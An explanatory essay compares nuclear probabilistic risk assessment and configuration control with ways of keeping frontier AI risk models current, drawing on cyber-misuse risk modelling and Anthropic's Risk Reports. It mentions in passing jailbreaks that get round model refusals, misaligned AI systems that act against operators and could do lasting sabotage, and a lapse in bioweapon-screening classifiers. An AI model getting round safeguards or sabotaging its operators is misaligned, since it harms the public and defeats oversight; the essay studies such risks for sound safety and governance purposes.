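# Keeping frontier AI risk models current across rapid model releases

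## What a frontier AI risk model is and why it goes out of date

A risk model is a structured estimate of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or frequency for each step. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the hazard is usually something the system can do, such as finding flaws in software or giving laboratory advice on pathogens. Harm follows if someone misuses that ability or if the operators lose control of the system. An AI model that scores well on a hacking test harms nobody until an attacker gets access to it, picks a victim, gets past the victim's defences and does damage. Writing down these steps lets people debate each one separately.

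Developers mostly manage risk more simply. Their published safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and when an AI model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer adds certain safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that this measures only the source of the risk. Without an estimate of harm, nobody can work out how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI do commit to modelling and estimating risk by "state of the art" methods. But the Code's drafters never defined the phrase, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what it should mean.

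### Probabilistic risk assessment

Much of the method comes from reactor safety, where engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to break an accident into sequences of events and combine their probabilities. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches forward according to whether emergency cooling starts and whether operators respond in time. Each path ends in a safe shutdown or a damaged core. A fault tree starts with one failure, such as emergency cooling not starting, and works back through AND and OR gates to the stuck valves, power cuts and human errors that could cause it. Fault trees can supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. For every path that ends in core damage, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the initial event by the probabilities along the path. The sum over these paths is the core damage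 frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale application of the two techniques, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from it but caution that classical PRA works where analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much easier for a reactor than for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

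### From a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, apply the same logic to people who misuse AI. They begin with scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity, their test case, the standard lists of each yield 560 combinations. They discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour attacks that have been common in the past.

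The risk model assigns four quantities to each remaining scenario: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Attackers and attempts are separate quantities because AI could increase the number of attackers by drawing in people who would not have tried before, or the number of attempts by letting experienced criminals work faster.

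They first fill in the numbers for a world without AI, using incident reports, case studies and published statistics, and an expert in the field reviews the result. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This tested only one reviewer in one field, though a failure would have cast serious doubt on the review.

The effect of AI is harder to estimate because hardly any direct data exist, so the modelers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score AI models. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. For each task, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to get through a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest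 plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. Interpolating between the tasks produces a curve from benchmark score to step probability. A simulation then repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from the experts' distributions and combines them, which gives a range of possible yearly damage rather than a single figure.

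They also use the curve to keep up with rapid releases. Red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI help, give richer evidence. But each exercise covers one AI model and soon becomes obsolete. Once the curve exists, assessing a new AI model requires only its score.

How finely to divide an attack into steps is a judgement call. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and show where AI helps most. But they also limit the risk model to particular routes, whereas an expert who gives one overall probability may have had other routes in mind without listing them.

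### An invented example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with round numbers, which here are made up and describe no real threat. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year at some kind of attack. Each attempt needs three steps: getting into the victim's network, taking control of it, and extracting a payment. The steps succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each figure holding for attackers who have already passed the steps before it. Then

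0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 100 × 0.01 = 1 expected success a year.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected yearly harm is the expected number of successes multiplied by the average loss per success.

This toy version shows that the effect of AI help depends on which step it improves. An AI system that made the first step certain would raise its probability from 0.5 to 1 and so only double the total, while one that made the third step certain would multiply the total by ten. A simple product also leaves out any link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it. If AI doubles the third step's probability to 0.2 and the better odds tempt attackers into 150 attempts, the result is 3 successes a year, but an assessor who updated only the third step would get 2. Murray and colleagues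 acknowledge that their own method does not model this link.

### What the cyber estimates are good for

The same team applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking tactics. The estimates draw on two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from schemes that pay people to report them. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.

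Nine human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Estimates for the other eight came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts came close to the humans on step probabilities (within 6% on average) but went as much as 70% lower on quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans also estimated a larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. This is the only available comparison, and it suggests that if the simulated experts err, their estimates are too low. The apparent reduction in risk from AI in two scenarios looks partly like an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average.

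The team does "not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time" and asks readers not to treat the results as a forecast. It thinks the estimates can support relative judgements, such as which steps of an attack to defend first. The warning also applies to updates. Revising a risk model keeps it current as the system changes, but if the first estimate was off by a factor of ten, a prompt revision using the same method may well repeat the error.

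### What changes in a deployed system

A risk model of this kind describes a system in use, of which the AI model is one part. Jackson and colleagues treat the whole system as the object of assessment, including its tools, interfaces and scaffold (the software that gives an AI model tools, memory, planning steps or other agents to work with). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. The table lists the main things that can change and where each would enter the invented example.

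| What changes | What happens | Where it enters the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains a new AI model or updates an old one | Any of the three step probabilities, often several together |
| Scaffold | Someone adds memory, planning or cooperating agents | Steps that take long chains of actions; attempts per attacker |
| Tools | The system gains a browser, a code runner or a security scanner | A step on which the AI model could previously only give advice |
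| Safeguards | The developer tightens or loosens refusals, filters or monitoring | The share of attackers who get help, which the example lacks |
| Access | A product for vetted customers opens to the public, or the weights become downloadable | The number of attackers |
| Price | Running the system becomes cheaper | Attempts per attacker |
| Post-deployment fine-tuning | The developer or an outsider trains the released model further | Step probabilities, and safeguards if the training strips them out |
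| Defenders outside | Potential victims patch, buy better detection or fall behind | Every step, in either direction |

Only a change to a model's weights usually comes with a new name and an announcement. A developer knows about its own price cuts and filter changes, but it may never learn of a scaffold built by an outsider, and nobody has a full view of the defenders.

Counting only announced releases, Anthropic put out four rounds of new models in fifteen weeks in 2026, the last two 21 days apart. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, published a score for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July ("Claude Opus 5"). Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (9to5Mac, "Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here") and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, "Anthropic unveils Claude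 Opus 5.5"). OpenAI's releases include GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February (its *System Card*) and GPT-6 Astra, whose rollout AFP reported on 3 September ("OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra"). OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with wider access to follow, so the number of people able to use it changed while the name stayed the same.

Expert elicitation can take longer than the time between model releases. For the ransomware scenario alone, Murray and colleagues needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and then a second round. They put the burden at up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. An assessor who started again with each Anthropic release in September 2026 could have been overtaken by the next release before finishing.

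### Wrong inputs, wrong structure, missing scenarios

A risk model can go out of date in several ways, which need different fixes. The simplest is that an input that was once reasonable becomes wrong. In the invented example, the figure for the third step might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 while the others stay the same, which raises the total from one success a year to three. Updating that figure fixes the model. But inputs rarely change one at a time, because abilities that help at one step tend to help at others. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If the figures for all three steps rise by half, to 0.75, 0.3 and 0.15, the total is multiplied by almost 3.4. An assessor who corrected only one of them would miss most of that increase.

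Several inputs to the cyber estimates go out of date in this way. Their "state of the art" is from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks; GPT-4o had solved 12.5% in May 2024. A reader can use the curve to get an estimate for a newer score, but this stops working once AI models solve every task, because two systems of very different ability then receive the same estimate. The curve also misses skills that the benchmarks don't test. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, so an AI model could get much better at deceiving employees without any change in the score used to estimate that skill.

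Sometimes a risk model's numbers are still correct but its diagram is missing a route. Suppose that in the example a new tool gives attackers a second way to take control of the network, which works 30% of the time and which they can try alongside the old one. The second step's probability of success becomes 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.3) = 0.44, and the yearly total rises to 2.2. Re-estimating the original route would not reveal the increase, because that route still succeeds 20% of the time.

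A risk model's structure may need to change for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues cite the Cl0p ransomware group, which was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A risk model that requires successful encryption includes a step that such an attacker skips. For reasons like this, Murray and colleagues expect to retire and replace risk models as well as update them.

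Their own risk models leave out the defenders' response and the effect of safeguards, both of which could come to matter. Defences stay fixed while attackers improve, on the argument that attackers adopt AI faster. Jackson and colleagues see this as typical, since most current risk models describe a likely attack against an assumed defence at one point in time. The team also assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, because even frontier AI models remain open to jailbreaking (prompts that get round their refusals), and suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. This factor should scale down only what AI adds, not the baseline, because attackers whom the safeguards turn away can still attack as they did before. If the example's one success a year rose to four with AI, and a quarter of attackers got through the safeguards, the estimate would be 1 + 0.25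 × 3 = 1.75. Multiplying all four successes by a quarter would give 1, wrongly implying that AI had made no difference.

The hardest fault to notice in a risk model is a missing scenario. It adds nothing to the total however capable AI becomes, and no parameter looks wrong. Adding the scenario later is also difficult because the method multiplies a baseline by the uplift from AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If that never happens today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so experts must estimate absolute numbers without historical data. The team says that threats no one has thought of require a different approach. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest leaving a generous margin in the assessed risk for the unforeseeable. They also warn of a separate group of risks that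 stay hidden until deployment exposes them, because of blind spots in the assessors' methods.

Murray and colleagues concede that choosing scenarios by their historical frequency makes such gaps more likely. For example, they might miss an AI agent that uses AI worms to attack autonomous vehicles. They think the omission is defensible because novel scenarios of that kind probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. They published that judgement in December 2025, so it applies only until the end of 2026.

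## The case for a living risk model under configuration control

A developer could keep one risk model for a system and revise it piece by piece, instead of commissioning a new assessment at every release. Reactor owners already do this with a living PRA, a probabilistic risk assessment that they keep matched to the plant as it is built and operated. They keep it current through configuration control, in which staff record every change to the plant, decide whether the PRA must change too, and track the changes they have not yet dealt with.

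When a reactor's owner replaces a pump, the risk analysts work out which parts of the probabilistic risk assessment the pump affects and redo only those. So the owner always has a risk estimate and a list of the known ways it is out of date, and can check whether any of them matter to the decision at hand.

### What reactor owners must keep current

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) write the standard for reactor probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Their 2009 edition requires owners to maintain and upgrade a PRA so that its representation of the plant is "sufficient to support the applications for which it is being used". The wording appears in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its inspectors, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control* (2024). How current a PRA must be therefore depends on what the owner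 uses it for.

The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, endorses most of that standard. A regulatory guide describes one method that the agency accepts, and owners may propose another. The guide gives three reasons why a plant's risk may change as it operates. New operating data can change what analysts know about how reliable the equipment is, the owner can change the plant or the way staff run it, and analysts can improve their methods, which changes the estimate even if the plant stays the same.

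Some reactor owners have a legal duty to keep the PRA current. Paragraph (h) of 10 CFR 50.71 (eCFR, *Maintenance of records, making of reports*) applies to companies with a combined licence, which lets them build and operate a reactor. Before first loading fuel, they must have a PRA that covers core damage and any radioactive release that could follow. They must then maintain it and upgrade it every four years until the reactor closes permanently. Each upgrade must cover every kind of accident and operating mode for which an NRC-endorsed standard existed a year earlier, so the required scope grows as the standards expand.

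Owners of plants with older licences mostly take on the duty to maintain their PRA in exchange for flexibility. For example, an owner may ask the NRC for permission to use its PRA to relax the treatment of less important equipment or to set its own test intervals. The inspection guidance describes the maintenance duty for each programme. Under the equipment rule, 10 CFR 50.69, the owner must review plant changes and operating experience, and update the PRA as appropriate, at least once every two refuelling outages. US reactors usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, so reviews can be three to four years apart.

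The newest rules allow a longer interval. The NRC published an optional licensing route called Part 53 in April 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The rule's text on eCFR requires owners to maintain the PRA, or whatever other risk evaluation they use, at least every five years.

These intervals are very long by AI standards. A PRA is living in any useful sense only if, between updates, analysts work on each change as it comes in.

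### From a change in the plant to a revised PRA

Configuration control starts with monitoring. The NRC expects owners to monitor all inputs to the PRA, including the plant's design, operating procedures, and testing and repair practices, and to collect new information such as failure records. Analysts also walk through the plant to check it against the drawings, since the two can differ.

Analysts need to know about a change to update the model, and they don't always find out. NRC staff visited eight plants, and at one of them the owner had added two diesel generators for emergency power. A controller would connect them only when both were running, but the PRA modeled one as enough. Operators could override the controller to use a single generator, but the PRA left out the chance that they would fail to do so. At another plant, engineers had replaced a valve like for like. The owner's procedure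 exempted such replacements from review, so nobody noticed that the PRA left out the chance of that valve failing to close. The replacement added no risk, but reviewing it might have exposed the gap.

Analysts log the changes, so between updates a plant can have two versions of its PRA. The official version is what the NRC calls the model of record, and the working version already includes some newer changes.

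The owner must then consider the combined effect of the pending changes on the PRA's results and on any decision that depends on them. Ten changes that each raise the core damage frequency by 2% raise it by about 22% if their effects multiply, and an owner who dismissed them one at a time would miss this increase. If a change would affect a decision, the NRC does not let it wait for the next periodic update. Analysts must add it to the PRA before the decision or account for it in the decision. An owner who submits a PRA in support of a request must also list the permanent plant changes that it leaves out and show by a sensitivity study (a recalculation under different assumptions) that they would not invalidate the result.

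When analysts do revise the PRA, they have to classify the revision as maintenance or an upgrade. The NRC defines an upgrade and treats every other change as maintenance. A revision is an upgrade if

- analysts use a method that the peer-reviewed PRA has not used before,
- they apply one of its existing methods in a different context, or
- the revision brings in requirements of the standard that did not apply at the last peer review.

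Only upgrades need a new peer review. The NRC reasons that reviewers have already checked the methods behind a maintenance change, and the owner has shown that it can apply them. The distinction does not depend on how much the estimated risk changes. A new failure rate would be maintenance even if it doubled the core damage frequency, while a new way of modelling operator error would be an upgrade even if it barely changed the total.

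The peer review of an upgrade covers only what the upgrade changed and should happen before the owner uses the new version to support a decision. Reviewers need experience doing that kind of analysis, and they may not review work that they or their direct supervisors performed or supervised. A method that is new to reactor PRAs needs an additional review. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorses, one unresolved serious finding bars the method from PRAs that support licensing requests, though the owner can still submit the method to the NRC for a decision.

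The last task is to revisit the decisions that used the old result. Operating rules limit how long a reactor may run with safety equipment out of service, and some owners have permission to calculate a longer limit from the PRA. One of the eight visits was to an owner with this permission that had last updated its failure data in 2016, with records that began in 2010. It blamed the delay on the staff time needed to introduce the programmes that rely on the PRA. It had checked that newer data would change the core damage frequency only slightly, but it had not checked the effect on the time limits, which depend on one part of that total and can change even when the total hardly does.

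These permissions also show how quickly staff can use a PRA once it exists. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), the current inspection procedure, has inspectors verify that owners assess the risk before they take equipment out of service for planned work. In an emergency, staff may do the assessment during the work, as long as it doesn't delay stabilizing the plant. Even if the owner revises the PRA only every few years, staff can use it to assess an arrangement of pumps and valves that will last one afternoon.

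The procedure has a useful rule for cases in which the risk numbers can't be updated fast enough. Suppose a pump fails unexpectedly and staff can't yet rule out that the same cause will also break its twin. An owner who wants the longer time limit must either include the higher chance of a double failure in the calculation or take extra precautions that the calculation doesn't already count.

### What inspectors check

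For years the NRC checked that a PRA matched the plant when it approved an owner's request, but did not routinely check again. Its staff came to see this as a gap, and the eight visits were part of the response. Voluntary guidance for inspectors followed in January 2024. In May 2026 the NRC added a review of selected parts of the PRA to a regular inspection procedure. The May version recommended a fixed number of reviews, but since 1 September 2026 the procedure has let inspectors decide how many to do.

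The NRC suggests that inspectors first ask how the analysts learn about plant changes, and whether that happens through a signed form or by word of mouth. Inspectors can then pick a significant modification and look for it in the change log. They check whether the owner has considered the changes together, classified each revision correctly and obtained a peer review for every upgrade. If an issue has been open for a long time, including any finding from an old peer review, they ask why and confirm that it has no significant effect.

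On the eight visits, NRC staff concluded that owners generally ran configuration control well enough to support their programmes, but found thin documentation and too much reliance on individual analysts' knowledge. Engineering changes reached the analysts by a well-defined route at most plants, but news from operations, maintenance and the rest of the industry tended to arrive informally, through personal contacts and owners' group meetings.

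The plants volunteered for these visits, so the rest of the industry could well be worse. The NRC treated its findings as potential issues, not violations, and did not work out how much each one changed the risk. The visits are decent evidence that owners can keep a PRA broadly in step with a slowly changing plant. They also suggest that the weak point is information from outside the engineering department, which an AI developer would depend on far more than a reactor owner does.

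### A configuration record for an AI system

An AI developer would first have to define the configuration in writing. The table sketches a seven-field record to be kept for each product. The last column uses the NRC's distinction to give examples of changes that would take assessors beyond the methods and contexts that reviewers had already checked.

| Field | What the entry holds | A change that would count as an upgrade |
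|---|---|---|
| Weights version | The exact version of the AI model and its benchmark scores | Scores beyond the hardest task for which experts gave estimates |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that come before each user's messages | Instructions for a specialist use that no scenario covers |
| Tools | Each tool, what it may do, and whether it can act on live systems | A tool whose effect the existing tests can't measure |
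| Scaffold | Memory, planning steps, number of agents, permitted running time | Runs that last for days when the tests last an hour |
| Safeguards | Versions of refusals, filters and monitoring, with measured failure rates | The first attempt to count safeguards in the estimate |
| Access tier | Who can use the system, and on what terms | Release of the weights for anyone to download |
| Fine-tuning service | Whether customers can train the AI model further, and what checks apply | The opening of such a service when no test covers fine-tuned copies |

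Two products built on the same weights can differ in every other field of their configuration records. A chat assistant with strict filters and a coding agent with access to a live network would need separate records, though both records could inform the same risk model.

Developers would also have to keep the assessors' tools under configuration control, as the NRC asks owners to do for the computer codes behind a PRA. For AI, these tools include the benchmark version, the simulation code and any AI model that stands in for human experts. If a team repeated the cyber estimates of Murray and colleagues with a newer AI model in the experts' place and the numbers rose, it would have to find out whether the threat had grown or the newer model just gave higher estimates for the same inputs. One way to tell is to run the newer model on the old inputs first.

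The NRC can exempt maintenance changes from peer review only because every PRA has already had a full one at the start. An AI developer would need to do the same initial review before adopting the exemption. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers from their cyber risk models for decisions, so those models are probably not ready to serve as the reviewed base.

### Adding a tool to an unchanged AI model

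The invented attack from before has 100 attempts a year and three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives one expected success a year. In this example, the developer has also promised to reconsider public access if the estimate goes above 1.5. The developer now wants to add a scanner that probes computer networks for weak points, without changing the model's weights.

Someone opens an entry in the record under "tools" and notes which quantities the scanner could affect, most obviously the probability of the first step, getting into the victim's network. Assessors rerun the relevant benchmark tasks with the scanner switched on and read the new probability off the existing curve. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the yearly total rises to 1.2, and the scanner passes when assessed alone.

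The log already holds two pending changes, however. A recent price cut raised the expected number of attempts from 100 to 120, and a scaffold with cooperating agents raised the third step from 0.1 to 0.12. Each of them also gave 1.2 when assessors looked at it separately. Even together they came to only 1.44. With the scanner added, the calculation is

120 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 1.73 expected successes a year.

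The total is now over the limit, although no single change came close to it. It may still be too low, because multiplying the changes together treats them as independent, and a scanner may help a group of cooperating agents more than it helps one. For this kind of reason, the NRC's guide calls for sensitivity analyses of key assumptions both individually and in combination. Here that would mean testing the system with the scanner and the new scaffold running together. If the third step came out at 0.15 in that test, the total would be 2.16.

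Whether this revision is maintenance or an upgrade depends on the tests. If the benchmark already contains tasks that a scanner helps with, assessors only enter a new score into a method that reviewers have checked, so the revision is maintenance. If the benchmark consists of closed puzzles with no network to scan, assessors would need a new method, such as counting how often the system gets into a mock company network, and the revision would be an upgrade. People who did not build the mock network would review it and the way its results enter the first step. They would have no reason to review the other steps or the baseline again.

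Finally, the developer returns to the decision that relied on the old figure. Instead of cancelling the scanner, the developer could offer it only to vetted customers, which would return the estimate to 1.44 if none of them is an attacker. It could also restrict access this way from the first day, while the review is still running, just as a reactor owner takes extra precautions while still unable to calculate the chance of a double failure.

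If a new tool made the old estimates for one factor of the ransomware scenario unusable, each expert would need to redo only five of their 50 sets of estimates.

### Changes that the developer never sees

A nuclear plant's owner approves every modification to it, including those that 10 CFR 50.59 allows without the NRC's prior consent. Nobody has that control over a widely used AI system. Outsiders write scaffolds, connect tools and, where they can download the weights, train the model further without telling anyone. A record kept by the developer would therefore describe a system that few attackers use.

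This objection is weakest for AI models that run only on the developer's servers. Customers' tool definitions and fine-tuning jobs pass through those servers, so the developer can log them. A customer's scaffold runs elsewhere, but the developer can periodically collect the best public ones and measure what they add. The record would hold only a sample of outside scaffolds, so the estimate would need a margin for better ones the developer hasn't found.

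Nuclear practice gives some support to this reply. Reactor owners don't control everything in their PRAs either. The NRC lists hazards that owners should consider, including dam failures, pipeline explosions and accidents at nearby factories. It also expects owners to follow what happens at other plants. In 2012 it warned the whole industry about a design weakness that could let the loss of one phase of the electrical supply go undetected. One plant that NRC staff visited about a decade later had still not assessed whether its PRA should account for this weakness, despite the formal warning. AI developers don't get even that kind of warning from the makers of hacking scaffolds.

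Configuration control can do much less for downloadable weights, because once a developer has published them, it can't log later changes, reverse them or withdraw the AI model. The NRC's rules for an incomplete PRA suggest the least bad course. An owner whose PRA leaves something out may use a bounding analysis to show that the missing part adds no more than a certain amount of risk, or may limit the decision to what the PRA does cover. Before deciding on release, a developer could likewise estimate the effect of the strongest fine-tuning and scaffolding it can manage and treat that as the system's configuration. After release, the developer could still use later entries to tell potential victims and governments how the risk was changing.

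### Failures that nobody has listed

Reactor analysts work from a long list of hazards, which in the NRC's guide includes avalanches, sandstorms, meteorites, and mussels that clog the cooling water intake. A plant owner can drop a hazard if a deliberately pessimistic calculation puts its contribution to core damage below one in a million per year. No comparable list exists for AI misuse, let alone for AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. A developer could therefore keep every number in its risk model up to date, and the model could still omit the scenario that eventually happens.

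Defenders of the method can reply that the reactor list was never complete either. It has grown over decades as analysts drew lessons from other studies, and regulators also learn from events at plants. Assessors can at least add a newly discovered scenario to a living risk model. This would usually count as an upgrade, so outside reviewers would look at how the assessors had modelled the scenario. A one-off assessment isn't updated, so its readers may never learn that someone has since found a gap.

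I find this reply only partly convincing, because it assumes that somebody adds the new scenario to the model. In the nuclear case, an outside body does much of that work. The four-year rule requires owners with combined licences to extend their PRAs to whatever the endorsed standards cover by then, even if their own analysts haven't thought of it. AI developers have no agreed standard to meet, as Jackson and colleagues found when they looked for a settled meaning of "state of the art". Until one exists, configuration control can keep a risk model faithful to the scenarios its authors chose, but gives little assurance that they chose the right ones. An up-to-date risk estimate may even make matters worse if readers take it to mean that the list of scenarios is complete.

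### Pace and new weights

Reactor owners get three or four years between updates to their risk models, and some still fall behind. Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 came about five weeks apart. At that pace, a developer would release about thirty rounds of new models in three years, along with many more changes to tools, prices and filters, and it seems certain to build up a backlog of updates.

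Most entries would be small, however, and assessors can leave small ones pending as long as they keep calculating the combined effect, which the scanner example shows they can do quickly. Peer review would be the bottleneck, because qualified reviewers who have not worked on the system are scarce and the developer can't hurry them without weakening the review. The developer can limit a new feature to vetted customers until the reviewers finish, but commercial pressure gives it an incentive to avoid review by classifying an upgrade as maintenance, a practice the NRC has inspectors to catch.

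New weights are harder to handle than a replacement pump, which affects parts of the PRA that an analyst can name beforehand. New weights can change every step of every scenario, and an entry that gives only the old and new version numbers doesn't show which steps changed. Assessors would therefore have to rerun all the benchmarks. If the scores still fall within the range that the experts considered, the update is quick, and it would count as maintenance under the NRC's definition even if the new AI model had doubled the risk.

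An AI version of the rule would therefore need a second test that sends any large jump in the estimate to outside reviewers, even when the method stays the same. Without it, outside reviewers might check a revised scoring formula while the assessors alone judged a far more capable AI model.

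## The case for revising on a fixed schedule

Configuration control depends on someone judging whether each change matters, and a developer in a hurry has reasons to decide that few do. A simple solution is to revise the whole risk model on dates set in advance, regardless of what anyone thinks has changed, so that nobody can postpone the work by calling a new scaffold minor.

Fixed dates also make the work easier to plan. Developers can book experts and outside reviewers early, and customers and regulators know when to expect the next estimate.

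Fixed schedules are also easy to audit. An outsider can check whether a report came out within six months from the publication dates alone. To check whether a developer rightly classed a change as maintenance, they would need to see the change, the tests and the old method. On the web page for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval had run out. Even this trivial delay was easy to find, although Anthropic also said it had defined the interval ambiguously. Such an audit doesn't assess the quality of the work, so a thin report published on time would pass.

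The strongest argument for a schedule is probably that some risks grow without any change to the product. Suppose that in the invented attack the developer leaves its product alone, but criminals gradually learn to use it and attempts rise by 4% a month. After six months, the rate has risen from 100 attempts a year to about 127, and expected successes have risen from 1 a year to 1.27. A log of product changes would have no new entries, but staff who have to re-estimate every quantity in February would at least ask about the number of attempts.

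### What Anthropic has to publish, and when

The main working example is Anthropic's Risk Report, introduced in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires the company to publish a report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases new models. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added the coverage date in July 2026 so that the report's writers would not have to work in very recent changes at short notice.

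A report covers every model that the public can use on that date. It also covers an unreleased model if Anthropic judges that using it inside the company could pose significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports. This includes at least any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The policy lists four threats that every report must address:

- AI systems that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
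- AI systems that stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that act against their operators' wishes, in settings where they could do lasting sabotage
- AI systems that automate research and development, above all research on AI itself

The list does not include cyberattacks by criminals, which Murray and colleagues modeled. For each listed threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

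Each report must also cover where Anthropic's safeguards departed from the last report's description, and whether its decisions to start using new models internally between reports still look reasonable. About once a year, an outside party must check whether the company followed the policy's procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

### What changed from one report to the next

Before the duty began, Anthropic produced a pilot report on models deployed by the summer of 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The first Risk Report followed in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the second report and cited recent cybersecurity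 incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Sources disagree on whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk from automated research rose between February and August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes the estimate as staying at "low", but with less conviction because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of both reports and describes the risk as "very low" in February and "low" in August, which would be a rise. Its February review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the "low"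 rating but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The August report also revealed a failure in the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on contractors' chats, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. A change log can easily miss this kind of fault, because a safeguard that has never run in one place produces no event to record. This failure only partly supports a fixed schedule. The regular report gave Anthropic an occasion to disclose the gap, but the scheduled February report came out about nine months into it, and according to rud.is Anthropic had not noticed the problem by then.

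The ratings don't show how much the risk grew between the reports. A move from "very low" to "low" could be a rise of 50% or a tenfold rise, and a large rise within one band would leave the rating unchanged. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. The July revision specified that the research threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. A judgement about that threshold in August is therefore based on a slightly different definition from one in February.

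Still, the reports have made public information that would probably have stayed private. The blogger thezvi was sceptical of them at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

### Between reports

Anthropic fills the gaps mainly with system cards, the documents that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Its policy also requires a separate analysis, which can appear in a system card, when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same requirement applies when Anthropic uses a model internally and judges that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In that case, the analysis is due within 30 days of the judgement.

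The table shows the main documents from the pilot onwards and why each came out when it did.

| Date | Document | Why it came out then | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot misalignment report | Practice for future duties | Models deployed by summer 2025 |
| 10 February 2026 | Sabotage report | A promise made with an earlier model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | The new policy | Deployed models |
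| 7 April 2026 | Alignment Risk Update | A new model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Second Risk Report | The schedule | Models as of 15 July |
| 9 November 2026 | System card | A new model | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November 2026 | Amended share prospectus | Plans to sell shares to the public | The expected pace of AI progress |

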